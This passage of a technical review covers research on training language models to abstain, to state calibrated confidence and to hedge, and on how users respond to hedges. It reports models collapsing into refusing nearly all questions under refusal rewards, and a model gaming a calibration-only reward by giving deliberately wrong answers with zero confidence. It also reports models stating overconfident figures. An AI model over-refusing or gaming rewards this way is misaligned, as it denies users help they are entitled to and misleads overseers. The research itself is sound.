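| Abstention earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by 3.7 points. It declined 84.5% of the hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. Unlike R-Tuning's, its tendency to decline did not carry over to mathematics, where it declined 2.7% of problems and answered 84.6% correctly.

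Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstention because it gives the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from right ones. That score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, TruthRL with a reward of 0 scores 56.6 − 3 × 19.4 = −1.6, while the version with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1. A team should choose the reward based on how serious errors are in its own application.

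TruthRL may have avoided collapse partly because the untrained model already gave more right answers than wrong ones, so answering everything did not lose points overall. Che and colleagues offer a similar explanation. This can't be the only reason, because in tests without documents, the untrained Qwen 7B got 30.6% of questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet the version trained with TruthRL still answered about a third of them.

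#### Rewards that depend on the question

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO's repeated attempts at each question to estimate how hard it is. If a share p̂ of the attempted answers is right, the formula values an abstention at 1 − 2p̂. An abstention therefore gains 0.5 when one attempted answer is right and three are wrong (p̂ = 0.25), and loses 0.5 when three are right and one is wrong. The threshold stays at 50%, but the gain or loss grows as p̂ moves further from it.

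Putting this value into the reward would raise the group's average on hard questions and so reduce the credit for a rare right answer. When the researchers tried it, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore adds the adjustment after comparing the rewards. Its benefit over TruthRL is slight. TIAR scored higher on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for TruthRL. Each method had a single training run.

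*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026), a study of search agents, reports the most extreme case of collapse into refusal. The agent received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. In theory, a refusal reward of 0.05 should make the agent refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. An agent trained from scratch with that reward refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. An agent trained the same way without the refusal reward got 49.3% right.

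An untrained agent can refuse in one sentence, but it seldom manages the several successful searches that a right answer takes. Standard GRPO may have made this imbalance worse. In a group with no right answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes a refusal reward of 0.05 count as much as a reward of 1 would.

Agents that first imitated 5,000 worked searches by a stronger model did not collapse, but they still lost many right answers when the refusal reward was fixed. The researchers replaced it with 1 − p^γ, where p is the agent's success rate on that question before this stage of training and γ is a "courage" factor. At γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 50%. At γ = 0.2, the best setting, that threshold falls to about 25%. A further correction lowers the refusal reward whenever the agent refuses more often than expected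 from the success rates. With γ at 0.2, the share of answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while right answers as a share of all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Even when trained from scratch, the agent refused only 24.6% of questions.

The costs of these methods are easier to compare per wrong answer avoided.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per ten wrong ones avoided |
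|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned reward of 0.3, Qwen 4B | 65.4% → 48.0% | 27.3% → 10.3% | 10.2 |
| TruthRL, Llama 8B | 60.3% → 56.6% | 39.5% → 19.4% | 1.8 |
| Fixed refusal reward of 0.2, search agent | 55.2% → 48.8% | 43.6% → 27.3% | 3.9 |
| Reward set for each question, search agent | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 1.5 |

Only the two search-agent rows share the same model, questions and starting point. TruthRL is compared with right-or-wrong training, and the tuned reward is compared with the untrained model. The search-agent results support setting the reward separately for each question, provided the developer has the resources to measure the success rates first.

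#### Stopping partway through an answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and stop it when its reasoning is going badly. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small probe to estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer will be right. Software ends the attempt when this estimate falls below the value assigned to abstaining. On olympiad mathematics, one small model was right 16% of the time. When the system abstained on 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. However, those right answers covered only 6.4% of all problems, so the system lost more than half of the answers the model would have got right. The method suits products where a person or a stronger model can take over the abandoned problems.

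### Reasoning training and questions with no answer

Much recent training rewards models for reasoning at length towards an answer that software can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes them worse at noticing when a question can't be answered. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't stated the dog's weight. A reply counts as abstention if it contains a refusal, a request for the missing detail or an explanation of why the question can't be answered.

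Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions without reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, which their training had covered. They often invented the missing detail, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. The researchers could test another series of models at each stage of training, and found that the stage with checkable rewards reduced abstention.

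This is probably because such training uses problems with known answers, so abstaining is never rewarded. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not state this in their answers. This resembles the probe result on collapsed models and suggests that training can recover the behaviour.

Pan and colleagues later ran newer commercial models on parts of AbstentionBench. The table shows how often they abstained when they should have.

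| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Mathematics problem with missing information | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer may have changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

These models were good at declining questions that nobody can answer, but they answered about a third of the mathematics problems with missing information. The last row is harder to interpret because the benchmark counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after a model's training data ended, and a model with newer data may know the current answer. Gemini 3 abstained least on this set and was the most accurate, which fits that explanation.

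One remedy is to include unanswerable problems in training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning reduced refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on them restored the refusals. Abstain-R1 also rewarded the model for naming what was missing. A developer can make suitable problems by deleting a necessary detail from answerable ones, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for their tests, and should keep the originals in the training set. The model then has to detect the missing detail, because it can't do well by declining every problem of that type.

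## Training a model to state its confidence accurately

A developer can train a model to answer doubtful questions and state how likely it is to be right, rather than teach it to decline them. A diagnosis with a 40% chance of being right can still help a user whose application crashes, provided the assistant states that chance honestly. Ordinary post-training tends to raise a model's stated confidence, partly because of raters' preferences and partly because of how developers score answers.

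### How preference training discourages hedging

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. They can't rate every reply the assistant produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen reply in each pair above the rejected one. The assistant then learns to produce replies that earn high scores. If the reward model gives hedged replies lower scores, the assistant learns not to hedge even when it is unsure.

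Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model with questions about capital cities. They gave it only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's", so the scores could not depend on whether the answer was right. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged openings averaged −1.86.

In the human choices used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Raters were biased against hedging, but they also slightly preferred plain text to text that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". The result is still overconfidence, because people tend to take a plain statement as a confident one.

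Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numbers. They made two copies of the same reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher score better, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. When the researchers asked models for confidence scores, those without preference training used a range of values, while those with it mostly gave scores near the top.

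*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias was still present in all five reward models it tested, including the one from the capital-city experiment and the leader of a current ranking. All five scored a wrong answer stated directly significantly higher than a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer began with this hedge, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A reward model should score a hedged right answer slightly below a direct right answer, as OpenAI's ranking does, but these models sometimes scored it below a wrong answer. All five are open models, and a company's private reward model may behave differently.

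#### Repairing the reward model

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a reward model's activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers to find a direction that corresponds to hedging, then subtracted the activations' component along that direction before the model calculated its score. Each reward model then scored direct wording higher on questions where it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged wording higher where it could not.

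Leng and colleagues changed the reward itself. In one of their two methods, software removes the confidence figure from the reply, gets a score r for the rest, and calculates

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and the average comes from recent replies. If a reply scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same figure subtracts 0.8. Their other method retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, that method cut calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training.

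Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them useful for open-ended questions. But both use the reward model's score in place of a check for truth, so a persuasive falsehood still gets a higher reward when the assistant states it confidently.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards also cause overconfidence

Training without human raters can still leave a model's confidence poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training a small Qwen model on the same data. Training it to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning with GRPO and a method that learns directly from preferred and rejected answers made calibration worse.

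Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A model trained by imitation sees both answers in those proportions and learns to give them matching probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, choosing between the answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always giving the first earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise treats overconfidence as a structural result of rewarding whole answers for being correct. The reward also does not depend on any confidence figure the model states, so training with it does not correct a figure that is too high.

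In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, were about 3% more accurate on average than models trained by imitation, probably because the GRPO models could reason before answering. But their confidence stayed close to 100%, much as it had been before training. A developer would like to keep the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning and also correct the confidence.

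### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

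Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That average is p², which rises with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

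For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Outcome | States 90% | States 40% | States 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Average | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |

Unlike the heavy penalties that made some models stop answering, RLCR's reward for an honest attempt is never negative on average, however hard the question.

The reward rises less when the model improves on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to p², while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.10 in both cases. This could slow learning on hard questions, though the average reward is still higher for the better answer.

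#### Why both parts of the reward matter

If a developer rewards calibration alone, the model could earn a perfect score every time by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

The choice of scoring formula matters too. The log score, another common measure, penalises a confident error without limit. If a developer combines it with a point for correctness, an honest answer earns on average

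p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the model's best answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, its expected reward is about −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The deliberately wrong answer earns more until p reaches about 65%.

Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one from five options. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and it was never right. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the log score did not cause this failure, but it gave slightly lower accuracy and worse calibration than the Brier score.

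### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence figure. They tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

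| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

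On HotpotQA, the calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the unfamiliar sets, the error was still 0.21, so stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model ranked its answers on these sets better than the alternatives did, so its confidence figures could still help a user decide which answers to check first.

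The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used less than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A three-way reward like those used to teach abstention also did little to improve stated confidence, leaving an error of 0.31. It teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold, which isn't enough to distinguish 60% from 90%.

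Training on mathematics gave similar results. Calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy was about 73% with both. In another version, Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate 500 worked analyses. This improved calibration a little more but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

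Other researchers have reproduced the improvement in calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues used an algebraically equivalent reward. It reduced calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and the rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence estimates.

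#### Whether accuracy suffers

The proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals require conflicting changes to the model's parameters, so training for both at once creates a trade-off. It proposes training for each separately.

RLCR's measured effect on accuracy varies by model. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, compared RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward on four sets of factual questions. RLCR was less accurate on all four for their Llama and Mistral models, by up to 5.7 percentage points, but more accurate on three of the four for a Qwen model. In Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, RLCR was about one point more accurate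 than the right-or-wrong reward on mathematics and about equally accurate on other subjects. The method that trains the two goals separately had no clear advantage in that study. Because RLCR may reduce accuracy by several points or not at all, a developer should also train a version with the right-or-wrong reward for comparison.

### Other behaviours to reward

RLCR needs questions with checkable answers and produces one confidence score for a whole reply. Other methods base the reward on wording, individual statements or the pattern of answers across several attempts.

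| What the developer rewards | What the user or software receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated reader's correct decisions | Wording that conveys confidence | Real readers may react differently |
| An accurate score for each statement | A figure beside each claim | Someone or something must check each claim |
| A figure that matches the model's own variation | Faithful confidence figures | The model may be consistently wrong |
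| Right answers that agree and wrong ones that differ | Agreement that indicates accuracy | The system must generate several answers |
| A warning during reasoning when the answer will be wrong | A signal to search or ask | The warning gives no probability |

#### A simulated reader

Two methods from 2024, linguistic calibration and LACIE, reward wording for its effect on a simulated reader. In LACIE, as Damani and colleagues describe it, a second model acts as a listener and infers the speaker's confidence, and the speaker's reward depends on that inference. If the listener takes "the conversion probably failed" to mean 70%, the speaker gets a higher reward when the conversion did fail than when it did not. In linguistic calibration, the simulated reader uses a long text to forecast the answers to related questions, and the writer gets a higher reward when the forecasts are accurate.

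This method trains the wording itself, including its tone, which may not match a separate confidence figure. But the assistant learns to inform the simulated reader. If that reader takes "probably" to mean 90% and the product's users take it to mean 65%, the assistant will sound too doubtful to those users.

#### A score for each statement

For long replies, a 2025 method called LoVeC has the model put a confidence score after each statement and rewards those scores separately. In the crash case, the model could give 99% to "the log shows an error in settings.json" and 60% to "the conversion failed". The developer then needs to check each statement in the training replies, usually with another model, and any mistakes in those checks carry over into the reward.

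#### Agreement with the model's own variation

In their 2026 study of metacognitive feedback, Liu and colleagues trained models to give each sentence a confidence figure that matches how consistently the model would repeat it. This match is the goal of faithful uncertainty. The developer already generates several answers per question during GRPO and can use them to measure consistency. The reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting.

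In the metacognitive part, the model predicts how faithful its own figures are. Suppose three of its four figures match the measured consistency, so the true share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 gets a self-knowledge score of 1, and a prediction of 0.25 gets 1 − (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.75. If the answer was more faithful than the others in its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 plus this score, here 2 or 1.75. So among the faithful answers, those the model judged more accurately have more influence.

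Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions, many about obscure subjects, and tested them on ten sets of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.77, and training with the metacognitive part raised it to 0.84. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness from 0.54 to 0.51, while training with the metacognitive part raised it to 0.83.

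Better faithfulness did not always make the model's consistency a better guide to the truth. On Llama, the Brier score comparing consistency with correctness was worse with the metacognitive part (0.26) than without it (0.20). On Qwen, it improved from 0.26 to 0.19. The choice of training questions also strongly affected accuracy. Liu and colleagues had Qwen rate its own faithfulness on each question, then trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Its accuracy was 55% before training, 57% after training on the selected questions, and 23% after training on randomly chosen ones.

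#### The spread of meanings

Yu and colleagues rewarded right answers for agreeing in meaning with the model's other attempts, and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. They did not use stated confidence. Suppose eight attempts give five matching right answers, two matching wrong answers and one different wrong answer. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven attempts, so it gets a reward of 4/7, or 0.57. Each of the two matching wrong answers disagrees with six of the other seven and gets 6/7, or 0.86. The remaining wrong answer disagrees with all seven and gets 1.

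This reward alone would give a stray wrong answer a higher score than a right one, so Yu and colleagues added a point for correct answers. They also gave the agreement reward a low weight at first and raised it during training. After training, the model's right answers should cluster while its wrong ones scatter, which would make semantic entropy a better guide to accuracy.

The table gives average calibration error and AUROC over four sets of factual questions. Rewarding Doubt is another method that trains a model to state its confidence as a number.

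| Model | Untrained | Rewarding Doubt | RLCR | Semantic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.17, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.78 | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.11, 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.26, 0.79 | 0.12, 0.76 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.11, 0.87 |
| Mistral | 0.20, 0.74 | 0.13, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.68 | 0.13, 0.80 |

Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers measured confidence. They used agreement among several answers for the untrained models and the semantic reward, and a single stated figure for the other two methods. Even the untrained models had a higher AUROC than RLCR. Comparing the semantic reward with the untrained models is fairer because both were measured by agreement, and the semantic reward improved both measures for all three models. It suits a product that can generate several answers per question and needs to decide which to show.

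#### A warning before the answer

A confidence figure at the end of a reply comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert an "uncertain" marker while it reasons, so that the system can search for evidence before the model settles on an answer. The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker and 3.5 with it. For a wrong answer, it lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If p is the chance of being right, the model averages 5p − 2(1 − p) points without the marker and 3.5p with it, so including the marker gives a higher average score when p is below about 57%.

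The trained system used a small probe to decide which markers should trigger a search. It searched for 88.2% of the wrong answers in a development set, up from 15.1% before training, and about 83% of its searches were for answers that would have been wrong. Accuracy across six sets of factual questions also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of that gain may come from formatting, because the share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

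For the crashing application, such a marker could prompt the assistant to read the release notes or ask for the log before it writes a diagnosis. This links confidence training to the third behaviour, asking for evidence, though the researchers tested only searches.

### When the confidence figure carries little information

A trained model can score well on average calibration even if its stated confidence hardly varies, doesn't depend on the answer it gave, or is inaccurate on new subjects. Testers can miss all three problems if they look only at the overall calibration error on familiar questions.

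#### The same few numbers for everything

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model states. Wang and colleagues call the range of figures a model uses before this training its confidence prior. When they asked three recent open models to answer mathematics questions ten times each, fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

A confidence figure that the model rarely states has little chance to become more common during training. If the model states 30% in one attempt per thousand, a group of eight attempts will include that figure less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that the push towards or away from a figure is proportional to how often the model uses it. A similar effect kept models that had almost stopped answering from starting again.

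RLCR lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, but the model's confidence figures stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A user working on hard problems would therefore see confidence figures suited to much easier ones.

Damani and colleagues had found the opposite, with figures spread across the whole range. The starting model may explain part of the difference, since most of their results come from a base model with no post-training. When they used Qwen3-8B, the model in the later study, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because another post-trained model, OLMo-2, reached 0.09.

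Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence the model states before reinforcement learning begins. The developer has the model answer each training question 50 times and scores each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each attempt's confidence target is halfway between its score and the success rate for that question. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right attempts get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate.

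The model then learns from equal numbers of examples for each target confidence value. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence values from all the attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to assign low confidence to wrong answers without learning to produce them.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
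|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking answers on other subjects, so the developer should keep the reinforcement learning stage. Wang and colleagues also found that starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for the other four training methods they tried.

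Large commercial models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six frontier models had to identify a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a reader could infer more from a confidence figure about which model had produced it than about whether the answer was right. This was one narrow task, and two strong models ranked their trivia answers by confidence very well in the tests by Meyer and colleagues. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's confidence will be as informative on one task as on another.

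#### Confidence that ignores the answer

Kim and Kang's tests suggested that a model may base its stated confidence on the question and hardly at all on the answer it gave. Such a model would state the same confidence for two different answers to one question, such as 1961 and 1962.

Putting the confidence figure before the answer makes this more likely, because the figure can't then be based on a finished answer. CoCA, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, uses this order. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.81 and its calibration error 0.20, compared with 0.82 and 0.14 for RLCR. On other subjects, it was better calibrated than RLCR but ranked answers slightly less well. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the order may not explain these results.

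Damani and colleagues tested whether the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR depends on its answer. They compared the confidence stated in 16 fresh attempts at each question with 16 confidence estimates for one fixed attempt. Confidence varied more across the fresh attempts, so it depended to some extent on the model's reasoning and answer. Yu and colleagues found that confidence was less stable in a Llama model trained with RLCR, which stated clearly different confidence for replies that meant the same thing.

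A developer can also add up the confidence a model gives to answers that can't both be true. If the model gives 80% to 1961 and 70% to 1962, the total is 150%, but it can't correctly exceed 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions.

#### Loss of calibration on new subjects

Results on unfamiliar questions matter most for a general assistant, since its users will ask about subjects outside its training data. Even after CalibSFT and RLCR, calibration error was twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. These experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and larger models may transfer better or worse.

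A developer should train the model on several subjects and, in each one, include questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. Removing evidence from some questions, as Damani and colleagues did, also gives the model practice at lowering its confidence when a document is missing. For a troubleshooting assistant, this could mean training on the same crash report with and without the error log.

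The format in which a model states its confidence also affects calibration. After CalibSFT and RLCR, Wang and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.16 on mathematics when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high", and 0.09 when it gave a probability to two decimal places. Training the model on precise figures is therefore reasonable even if users will see only phrases. If the assistant later covers a new subject, the developer should correct the figures again using a fresh sample of answers.

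## How users respond: trust, reliance and satisfaction

A well-calibrated assistant may not help users if they ignore the uncertainty it states or stop using it. Researchers have tested how people react to hedges, refusals, sources and questions, but their measures differ. Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with a reply or the assistant as a whole. Trust is the belief that the assistant is reliable, or a willingness to depend on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers can also measure the accuracy of the user's final decision.

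One of these four outcomes can be good while another is bad. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the user with the crashing application to delete the settings folder. The user may like the clear answer, trust the assistant and lose the settings. Another user may rely on the assistant appropriately by rejecting the advice, but still make a wrong decision by choosing a different fix that doesn't work.

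### Hedges can lower agreement and raise accuracy

In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these three groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

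| Group | Agreed with the system | Final answers correct | Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | Desire to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked | Not asked |

When the system used first-person hedges, people agreed with it less, answered more accurately and were less keen to use it than when it didn't hedge. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. The study did not measure satisfaction. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as any other group and took less time, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time.

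The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Hedging still helped because it changed how people responded to wrong answers more than to right ones. In the first-person group, hedging a wrong answer raised the share of people who got the question right from 43.6% to 52.0%, while hedging a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%.

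These figures suggest roughly how accurate a system can be before random hedges stop helping. If the system is right with probability a, hedging gains 8.4(1 − a) points on wrong answers and loses 3.0a points on right ones, so the gains and losses balance when a is about 74%. For impersonal hedges, which gained 15.2 points on wrong answers and lost 11.7 on right ones, they balance at about 57%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to a more accurate system, but random hedges probably wouldn't help users of an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

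Part of the benefit seems to come from people checking the answers. In the first-person group, people said they searched the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When a wrong answer had no hedge, they still got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general.

Reliance also depends on the exact wording. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance. "I'm not sure" had a far weaker effect in the medical experiment, probably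 because people there could also use a detailed answer and links.

### What users think the assistant knows

A hedge is more useful if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well a model's answers convey its confidence to users. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

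The researchers measured two gaps between people's estimates and the model's confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the share of answers that are right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. They probably did so more than they would in everyday use, because the researchers had selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

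The researchers showed other participants explanations that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. This supports matching hedges to a confidence estimate, as the phrase scales described earlier do. Given the effect of length, a developer whose assistant lists sources and reasons should check that users respond to what these additions say and not merely to how long they are.

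This experiment measured trust in individual answers, not satisfaction. Users who can better estimate whether an answer is right won't necessarily make better decisions.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI hedges the right or the wrong replies. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI worker tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the worker's board, so they can't tell from a message such as "I placed the pink piece" whether the worker chose the right pink piece.

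The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded moves, of which only about 36% were right. Participants rated how likely each move was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the worker to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Between 41 and 43 people saw each of the five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
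| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The same, with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message, with the worker's board visible | 65% | 30% |

When people saw only the original message, they accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. Adding a description of the piece, with no expression of doubt, reduced reliance on wrong moves because people could compare the description with what they had asked for.

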